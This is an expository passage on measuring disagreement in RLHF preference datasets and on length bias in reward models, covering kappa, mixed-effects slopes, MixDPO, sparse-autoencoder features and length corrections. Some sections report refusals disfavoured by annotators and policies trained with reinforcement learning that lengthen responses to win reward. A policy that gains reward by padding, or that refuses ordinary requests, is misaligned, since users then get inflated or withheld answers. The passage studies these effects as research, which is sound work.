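At q = 0.8 the repeat rate is 0.68, but a model that always predicted the favoured response would be right 80% of the time. If instead the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the repeat rate and the best possible accuracy are both 68%. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. The impersonal figure also needs care, because a majority computed from a set of votes will match those votes better than it would match new ones. A fair comparison uses choices that were not used to compute the majority.

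Some PRISM participants happened to rate two very similar exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such cases, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Forty-four of these involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

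Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to material that gives nobody a reason for a stable preference, such as greetings. They attribute another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, the main pattern for questions about values. If they are right, some apparent differences in viewpoint would disappear when participants rated the same responses again. But a participant may place an unnumbered slider differently on different days and still rank two responses the same way, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent pairwise choices are.

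Annotators who answer consistently may also disagree because they interpret an instruction differently, rather than because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both would give consistent answers if retested, so their disagreement would look like a stable difference in preference even if it came from an ambiguous instruction.

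### Graded answers and kappa

The measures so far treat every dissent alike. When annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response, researchers can take that into account. *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging only if annotators choose different responses and at least one of them holds more than a slight preference. A common summary of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two annotators, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

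$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The chance figure assumes that each annotator keeps their own overall frequency of answers but gives them independently of the other. Weighted kappa replaces simple agreement with a penalty for the distance between two answers. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

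O_ij is the share of response pairs on which the first annotator answers i and the second answers j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Answers range from −2 (the first response is much better) to 2 (the second is much better). The penalty is 1 when the two annotators answer 1 and 2, and 16 when they answer −2 and 2. *Diverging Preferences* reports a low weighted kappa for MultiPref (0.268) and for HelpSteer2 (0.389, including the annotations that NVIDIA had discarded).

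The weights do not distinguish a reversal of preference from a difference in strength. The penalty is 4 for answers of −1 and 1, which correspond to different winners, and also for answers of 0 and 2, which do not.

Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are distributed. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement but a kappa of 0, because chance agreement is also 99.5%. In the small example, if the majority's choice is listed first in every pair, annotators 1 and 4 also have a kappa of 0, despite agreeing on three of the four pairs. If the order of the responses in pairs 2 and 4 is swapped, their kappa rises to 0.5, although their preferences are the same. Random ordering largely removes this problem in a large dataset, but kappas from differently balanced datasets are still not directly comparable.

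### Spread across annotators

Movva and colleagues measure disagreement about one feature at a time, and people need not judge the same pairs. They use a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an average effect together with how much it varies between individuals. For annotator a,

$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + b_a z + \gamma \ell), \qquad b_a \sim N(b, \tau^2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, z is how much more strongly the first response shows the feature, and ℓ is the difference in length. Each annotator a has their own slope b_a, which is positive if they like the feature and negative if they dislike it. The standard deviation of these slopes is τ, so a large τ means that annotators differ a lot in how much they like or dislike the feature.

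The estimation has two stages. Movva and colleagues first fit a separate regression to each annotator's choices, which gives a slope and a standard error. They then pool the slopes in a way that separates real variation from the error in each estimate. This requires annotator identifiers, many choices from each person and a score for the feature in every pair. (They obtained their features automatically from the response texts, with a sparse autoencoder.)

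In Community Alignment, annotators varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists, with a spread of τ = 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most varied feature. Most preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs, which corresponds to an average slope of about −0.38.

This method shows what people disagree about, which a divergence rate cannot do. Its weakness is that it assumes the slopes follow a bell curve. In the population from the previous section, where 70% have a weight of +2 on religious viewpoint and 30% have −2, the slopes have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.83. A bell curve with those values puts 33% of people below zero, close to the actual 30%, but it also puts many people near zero, where there are none.

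### MixDPO and the strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, propose a measure that works with a single label per pair and no identifiers. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies the difference in reward by a fixed number, the preference strength, before converting it into a probability. MixDPO lets that strength, s, vary:

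$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\sigma(s \, \Delta r)\big]$$

Here Δr is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Training learns the distribution p(s) along with the model, and the variance of s measures diversity. Imai and colleagues found that this variance was generally highest for Community Alignment, lower for PRISM and lowest for HH-RLHF, which fits how the datasets were designed. The details varied with the language model and the type of distribution.

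But s is always positive, so everyone in the model prefers the response with the higher reward, and people differ only in how reliably they choose it. MixDPO therefore cannot represent two firmly opposed camps. For viewpoint, the disagreement that matters is over what quality is, but Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model only how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality.

The learned variance is also hard to compare between datasets, because multiplying every strength by ten and dividing every reward difference by ten leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows the same kind of ambiguity for models that give each response both an average reward and a variance. In one of Imai and colleagues' comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment had both a higher average strength and a higher variance than HH-RLHF,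 so part of the difference in variance may be a difference in scale.

### Measuring the responses as well

Suppose the two responses in pair 3 differ only in length. The disagreement over the one highly contested pair is then about length, and the 25% figure contains no information about values. This worry is realistic because *Diverging Preferences* found verbosity to be the most common cause of disagreement in the samples it examined from MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

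Now suppose pair 4 offers two secular replies to the user who is struggling with a loss, and one is more thoughtful. All five annotators choose it. Two of them might have preferred a religious reply, but the vote is still 5–0, and every measure based on labels counts it as consensus.

Detecting this requires measuring the responses themselves. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in each pair. They found many more highly similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. The calculation needs no labels, so a developer can run it before paying annotators.

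Embedding similarity is a crude measure, however. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and a statistically insignificant 0.14 with the ratings of form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. Two responses to one prompt share a topic, which raises their embedding similarity whatever opinions they express. A religious and a secular reply to the grieving user could therefore score as near-duplicates.

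Coverage addresses viewpoint directly. Zhang and colleagues define it as the proportion of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. For sets of four responses drawn independently, average coverage of traditional values was 15%. If each response has the same independent chance q of expressing the value, coverage of a set of four is

$$1 - (1 - q)^4$$

so 15% corresponds to only about 4% of individual responses, and pairs drawn in the same way would have a coverage of about 8%. Like the divergence rate, coverage rises with the size of the set, and figures for pairs and sets of four are not comparable.

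Someone has to choose the values in advance and decide which responses express them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses, with an accuracy of 80–91% on those they had labelled by hand. Errors matter most for rare values. If 5% of responses were wrongly classified as expressing a value, the measured coverage for sets of four would be 19% even if no response expressed it.

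A set of replies can also have high coverage of one value without giving annotators a choice about it. If all four replies are religious, they fully cover religious values, but an annotator who wants a secular reply cannot pick one.

A developer who has both kinds of measure can calculate the divergence rate for only the pairs whose responses differ in viewpoint. If no responses in the small example differ in viewpoint within a pair, that rate is undefined, but the rate for the whole dataset is still 50%.

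## What differs between the responses people are asked to compare

Coverage detects only the values that a researcher thought to look for. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds differences between responses without a predefined list. They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), which collects votes from people who compare two chatbots' answers. The Reddit dataset in this section is Stanford Human Preferences, which pairs Reddit users' comments and treats upvotes as the choice. It is separate from the TL;DR summaries.

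### From two responses to a list of features

The method converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding from the other. This removes most of what the two responses share, such as their topic, much as a shared viewpoint cancels out of the difference in reward. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because few of the 1,536 numbers correspond to anything a person would recognise.

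Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a short list of ingredients. Here there are 32 ingredients, called features, and each has its own direction d_j in the space of embeddings. The network approximates the difference between responses A and B as

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j \, d_j$$

The network sets most of the z values to zero, so only about four features are active in a typical pair. Because so few are active, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive z_j means A shows feature j more strongly than B, and a negative one means the reverse. The network never receives the annotators' choices, so its features describe measurable preferences rather than expressed ones.

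Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. If its judgments do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. Of the 32 features, 31 passed this test in Community Alignment, and 23 passed in PRISM. The average correlation across the datasets was 0.33, so the descriptions are rough. Movva and colleagues advise reading some examples before relying on a description.

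Only the last step uses the annotators' choices. It fits the regression from the previous section with a single slope, β, for all annotators, so β measures an average preference. Controlling for length keeps a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" from appearing preferred only because longer responses tend to win. Movva and colleagues convert β into the difference in win rate, at equal length, between responses that show the feature more strongly than the alternative and responses that show it less strongly.

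The table lists some of the features they found.

| Dataset | What one response does and the other does not | Share of pairs | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying in a few words | 23% | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| PRISM | States firm opinions instead of staying neutral | 22% | −8 |
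| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% | −25 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | 16% | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | 23% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
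| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |

### Refusals in PRISM, topics in Community Alignment

PRISM pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Participants asked about abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but the features on these topics describe whether a response gives substantive information or discusses the matter neutrally. None of the 23 descriptions covers which side a response takes. If one response defends abortion rights and the other stays neutral, a participant who picks the neutral one may dislike that opinion or dislike responses that give any opinion. Distinguishing these two reasons would require other pairs in which a response argues against abortion rights.

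Participants' own written answers are more varied. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) combines hand coding of PRISM's open-ended answers with regression analysis. It finds that people who all value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways and openly disagree about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. PRISM's pairs allow some test of the last two disagreements, because responses often differ in whether they refuse and whether they mention being an AI. Conflicting definitions of truthfulness are much harder to see in a pair of 50-word replies.

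Community Alignment annotators received the same instruction as PRISM participants for starting a conversation about values. The responses they compared differ in content, including whether they respect tradition, raise social justice or the environment, and are optimistic or critical. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference from PRISM to PRISM's independent sampling from many models and Community Alignment's request for diverse values. That seems likely, but the datasets also differ in their participants and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generating responses together. Many of the Community Alignment features are also differences of topic rather than viewpoint, such as whether a response suggests luxury options or outdoor activities.

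In PRISM's opening turns, the responses people compare usually come from different models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM users' data. They then used 84 features of each response and the dataset's metadata to explain which pairs the reward model got right. The strongest determinant was which models had written the responses. The reward model did much worse on pairs where the annotator had rejected a generally popular model's response, unless it had seen those pairs in training. In Community Alignment, a reward model can't use the identity of the model that wrote a response to predict which one people prefer, because one model wrote all the candidates for each prompt.

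*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings, comparing responses to the same opening prompt. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding twelve features of the text raised this to 25.6%. Models differ in competence, manner, readiness to answer and possibly political leanings, so some of that 19.5% could reflect viewpoint. But when a participant consistently favours one model over another, the ratings give little evidence of which of these differences mattered.

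Among the features of HH-RLHF are clarifying questions, professions of uncertainty, refusals and brevity. None of the descriptions names a political or religious position.

### Viewpoints too rare to appear on the list

A list of 32 features can miss a contrast that occurs in only a few pairs. Four features are active at a time, so the average feature appears in about one pair in eight. The rarest feature on PRISM's list, about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, appears in 2% of pairs. A contrast between religious and secular replies that appeared in 0.5% of pairs would probably not get its own feature. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, though, that would be 100 comparisons, enough for a rough estimate of the average preference.

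When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they obtained 72 distinct ones instead of 24. They kept the shorter list partly because the extra features did not improve predictions of which response annotators chose. That test is sensible for most purposes, but it would exclude a viewpoint that divides annotators evenly, because such a viewpoint does not help predict the average choice. The lists are good evidence that contrasts in viewpoint are uncommon in PRISM and HH-RLHF, but they can't establish that there are none.

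The method could also miss some contrasts, because replies that take opposite sides on a question can have similar embeddings. It did find several features related to values in Community Alignment, but it may find such features more easily when the replies also differ in subject.

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because people may choose between those responses mainly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. Responses to such prompts seldom differ in viewpoint, so the share of pairs that do is probably lower in the full datasets than in the filtered ones. The researchers also removed non-English prompts, which may have hidden some cultural differences.

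### Labelling values directly

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorts the conversations in HH-RLHF into seven categories of values derived from the philosophical literature. Five researchers labeled 6,501 conversations, and a classifier trained on their labels then sorted the whole dataset. Two categories about seeking information or knowledge covered nearly two-thirds of conversations, while the category for justice and human or animal rights covered 1.76%.

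The shares were almost identical for chosen and rejected responses. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. This is only weak evidence that annotators were choosing between responses with the same values, because each label applies to a whole conversation, including the user's messages, and the two versions of a conversation differ only in the final reply. The classifier also processed no more than 128 tokens, so in long conversations its input may not have included that reply.

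Even with perfect labels, the totals for chosen and rejected responses could be equal while the two responses in every pair differed. If the chosen response were religious and the rejected one secular in half of all pairs, and the reverse were true in the other half, both groups would be 50% religious. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily in sentiment, politeness and refusals, and concludes that no single feature separates them. That is true of the two groups as a whole, but they would also overlap almost completely if each chosen response were slightly more polite than the rejected one in its pair.

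The audit is more informative about prompts than about responses. A user who asks where to get a flu vaccine counts as seeking information, whatever the reply. Most of HH-RLHF consists of requests for information or knowledge, which leave less room for viewpoints to differ than questions about rights or justice do.

### What annotators chose

Movva and colleagues found that people tend to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across datasets. In Community Alignment, a direct and practical answer gained 36 points over one that turned the question into an ethical or social critique. The results for formatting are less consistent. In PRISM, leaving out lists and step-by-step instructions had a small positive effect of 5 points, whereas Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that PRISM participants gave higher ratings to responses with lists and headings.

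Some features that involve values also predict choices in Community Alignment. But the preference for practical details over spiritual reflections may have little to do with spirituality. Someone who asks how to plan a trip is likely to reject a reflection on the meaning of travel, whatever their beliefs. Movva and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the penalty on responses that bring up sustainability. These effects are correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them. A reward model can still learn these correlations, and may then penalize responses about spirituality or sustainability even when the user asked about those topics.

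Movva and colleagues tested how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by using them to predict the annotators' choices. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a pair that the first response won above a pair that it lost, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The two were nearly level on LMArena, at 0.700 and 0.716. On HH-RLHF they scored 0.587 and 0.789, so the features miss most of what the reward model had learned about those choices. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the features don't capture whether a response is correct for its particular prompt.

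Some annotators in the Community Alignment project explained why they preferred a response, which provides another check. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair. Of the explanations, 60.4% matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of inactive features. The gap is large, but the matches with inactive features suggest that some feature descriptions are general enough to fit almost anything.

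In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for the list that best reproduces judgments people have already made. A language model reads a pair of responses, together with the winner, and proposes principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the principles that agree with the recorded choices most often make up the constitution.

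On artificial data built from rules such as preferring cats to dogs, with ten pairs per rule, the constitutions often came close to the original rules. The method can apparently find an arbitrary taste when the paired responses differ on it. But it discards any principle that doesn't improve the match with recorded choices, so it drops both the differences that annotators ignored and those that split them evenly. Several constitutions may also fit the same data equally well.

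Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using ten features from each method per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, whose principles tended to be more general. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, used a third method, which looks for descriptions that help a language model reproduce the text of preferred responses. With 50 such features, they predicted 68.1% of choices in HH-RLHF, compared with 68.9% for 14 features written by experts. On the Reddit comments, the automatic features predicted 67.9% of choices and the expert features 65.9%. Five automatic features alone predicted 63.6% of choices in HH-RLHF and 61.9% on the Reddit comments, so a few broad qualities account for much of what these lists can predict. Because the features come only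 from preferred responses, they are less useful for showing how two responses differ.

Findeis and colleagues also tried to explain why two groups of PRISM participants, born in different regions, differed from the average in their opinions of particular models. One group liked Mistral 7B more than others did, and its constitutions favoured concise responses. The other disliked Llama 2 7B, and its constitutions often favoured more detail. The difference between the regional groups was therefore described in terms of how much to say, though one might expect culture to matter. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, with no separate pairs for testing.

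Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for an effect of viewpoint in PRISM's later turns, where both responses came from the same model. Phrases that signal several points of view had no detectable association with ratings, but opposite effects could have cancelled out if some participants liked these phrases and others disliked them. They also measured how similar each response was to the participant's own self-description, which differs from person to person, and found no detectable association with ratings there either. Both measures are crude, though, and two responses from the same model may barely differ in viewpoint.

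Participants gave some weight to values when explaining why they chose their favourite opening response. On average, they scored "reflects my values" at 67 out of 100, compared with 83 for both helpfulness and fluency. These scores may reflect how much participants liked the response more than how it differed from the alternatives.

### When datasets disagree

To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same features in 10,000 pairs of responses from each dataset. Flippant jokes made people more likely to choose a response on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt a response's chances more than any other tested feature. Reddit users favoured responses that emphasised harms and negative consequences, whereas Community Alignment annotators tended to reject them.

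The datasets conflict most over refusals. LMArena voters overwhelmingly chose against them, often in favour of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, while HH-RLHF annotators tended to prefer responses that turned down violent or illegal requests. Findeis and colleagues found a related conflict over neutrality. The principle of choosing neutrality over information applied to 46% of PRISM pairs and matched people's choices in 58% of those. On LMArena it applied to only 10% of pairs and matched 41% of the choices. The PRISM figure seems to conflict with the penalty for declining to give an opinion, but the principle may cover both balanced answers, which participants liked, and evasive ones, which they did not.

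Such preferences carry over into trained models. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed their labels and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a standard safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Evidently, a modest number of pairs that differ clearly on the relevant feature can change which responses a reward model scores higher. However, the reversed labels all pushed the model in the same direction, and labels about a contested viewpoint would not.

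Developers often train on several datasets at once, but combining datasets, such as Reddit with HH-RLHF, does not necessarily supply the variety that each lacks. If every response in one dataset is religious and every response in another is secular, no annotator ever chose between the two viewpoints, and the weight on religion still cancels out in every pair.

Jokes are different because each dataset contains pairs in which only one response is joking. If the reward model cannot infer from the prompts which dataset a pair came from, the opposite preferences will largely cancel out, as they do in any evenly divided population. If it can, it will learn that jokes suit questions that sound like Reddit posts, so a Reddit user who dislikes jokes will still get them. Either way, it does not learn that some people like jokes more than others do.

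The conflicts are also weak evidence that Reddit users and HH-RLHF annotators hold different values. The Reddit users were voting on other people's comments, in forums with their own customs, while the annotators were paid to judge an assistant. The same person might well upvote a joke on Reddit and reject it from an assistant.

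## How much of the recorded preference is a preference for length

Movva and colleagues held length constant when they estimated the effects of other features, because longer responses tend to win. Discussions of "length bias" often merge three claims: that the responses in a pair differ in length, that annotators choose the longer one more often than not, and that reward models exaggerate this tendency. Each can be true without the next. For example, if annotators chose the longer response in 55% of pairs, a reward model could learn to favor length slightly or to score responses mostly by length.

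### The 2023 experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical questions and answers count as choices. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instruction determines the label, so the dataset contains no human choices.

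| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average response before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
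| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The longer response won more often in all three datasets, but the tendency was weakest in WebGPT, the only one with labels from annotators. Always choosing the longer response achieved almost half of the reward models' advantage over chance.

Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where gains cannot come from greater length. On WebGPT, these gains made up only 2% of the total gain in reward, although that figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell in the same band. The share was 15% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Stack model had less room to gain from length because its responses were already close to the length limit.

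They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

This reward is highest when a response reaches a target length of L tokens, which was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It doesn't measure what a response says, yet optimizing for it reproduced most or all of the improvement in win rate.

The judges in this comparison were OpenAI models that simulated human annotators, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone does not explain the result. Taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more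 descriptive.

### From a slight tendency to a strong one

Among responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although annotators chose the longer response only 56% of the time. This correlation could occur even if the reward model did not exaggerate the annotators' preference for length. If length were the only feature that helped predict their choices, the most accurate reward would depend on length alone and still give the longer response only a 56% chance of winning.

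Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, provide more direct evidence from HH-RLHF. Annotators had chosen the longer response in about 58% of the test pairs. A standard reward model agreed with them 80.7% of the time when they had chosen the longer response, but only 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter one. It therefore ranked the longer response first in about 65% of pairs:

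$$0.58 \times 0.807 + 0.42 \times (1 - 0.569) \approx 0.65$$

The same calculation gives 69% for a second reward model, built on a different language model. We should expect some exaggeration from any model that has to rank one response first, because a weak tendency then decides every pair in which nothing else stands out. Reinforcement learning amplifies the tendency further, as it did when it turned a 65–35 split over religious replies into odds of hundreds to one.

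Training may add to the problem. Singhal and colleagues tracked how far apart a reward model scored the two responses in each training pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero. In the few pairs with large gaps, the model usually scored the longer response higher, even when annotators had preferred the shorter one.

They also balanced the datasets by deleting pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little apart from length, though it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model trained on balanced labels can evidently still favor longer responses. For a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the correlation was about −0.3, probably because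 refusals are short.

### Reward models corrected for length

In an early correction, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the effect of length, then discarded the second model before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted a curve that predicts reward from length, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with the curve's predictions. In their data the curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would overcorrect long responses.

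After this correction, the reward model agreed with annotators on 73.6% of pairs where they chose the longer response and 65.7% of pairs where they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that the model ranked the longer response first in about 57% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the annotators did.

Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer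 above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and seem to have gone too far. Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by finding the direction in a model's internal representation that separates padded from concise answers, and removing it.

Correcting for length can also make something else worse. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning in *Reward Bias Substitution*, responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They also reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers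 several features at once, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, but a method like this can correct only for features that someone has listed. There is also little reason to expect a reward model that puts less weight on length to put more on viewpoint, because confidence, tone and formatting differ in far more pairs than viewpoint does.

### Datasets in which length predicts little

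In Community Alignment, length barely predicts which response people chose. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that picking the response with more words matched 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices, and picking the one with more characters matched 49.6%. The effect was also small in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* analysed, where chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

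The way Community Alignment was built probably explains much of this. One model wrote all the candidates for a prompt together, so they may have been similar in length. In datasets that compare responses from different models, the longer response may also come from the more capable model. Some annotators may also prefer longer responses and others shorter ones, which would cancel out in the total. A figure near 50% doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't mean that annotators chose by viewpoint, since their strongest known preference in this dataset was for lists over prose.

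Limiting response length does not necessarily remove its influence on ratings. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, but length still had the strongest association with ratings of the twelve text features that Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, after controlling for which model wrote them. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the difference was 1.8 points.

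The effect was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, where viewpoint might be expected to matter most. Participants who said it was important for a model to reflect their values gave length less weight than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had not predicted this, so it needs confirmation, but it is what we would expect if some people look past length when values are at stake.

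### Whether people are wrong to prefer longer answers

Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder that keeps a reward model from learning what people want. One objection is that longer answers often contain more of what people want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than not, and so did an answer filled with unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. GPT-4 apparently favored information rather than length itself, though people may judge differently.

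Some human data supports the reply. PRISM participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that a preference independent of length is the right target, since users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail.

But people can also mistake length for quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer without being safer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written to different standards of quality. The lawyers chose the document written to the higher standard 67% of the time, but it was usually also the longer one. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker document to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the better documents' advantage was associated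 with length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. This implies that after the reversal, the lawyers chose the weaker but longer document more than half the time. Yang and colleagues caution that length may be part of quality in law, where good work covers edge cases, and the rewritten documents may have covered more of them.

The reply is therefore right that removing every effect of length would discard real preferences, but that does not justify treating every preference for length as a real one. The distinction usually matters little for the question of missing viewpoints, because an annotator's choice of a longer answer gives no information about their values, whether they chose it for its useful detail or because it looked thorough.

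A preference for length matters more when length is correlated with viewpoint. A reply that sets out both sides of the abortion debate will usually be longer than one that defends a single position. A reward model that scores longer replies higher will therefore score balanced replies higher, even if annotators chose them only for their detail. But correcting for length may remove a genuine preference for balance.

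### How average accuracy hides a viewpoint

Developers commonly judge a reward model by the share of held-out choices it predicts correctly, but this average can hide large changes. When Zhao and colleagues corrected for length, accuracy fell 7 points on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer response and rose 9 points on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%.

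A preference about viewpoint is much easier to miss, because it affects fewer pairs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test pairs differ only in whether the reply is religious, and that length largely determines which reply people choose in the rest. A reward model that ignores religion will get about 50 of the 100 right. In the population from the earlier example, where people choose the reply they favour 88% of the time, a model given each person's view would get about 88 right. Accuracy on those pairs would rise by about 38 percentage points, but overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.38 points.

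If the two models also disagree on 10% of the other pairs for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points, so the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Using length slightly better on the other 9,900 pairs could easily raise accuracy by more. A developer who picks the model with the highest average accuracy may therefore pick one that has learned nothing about religion.

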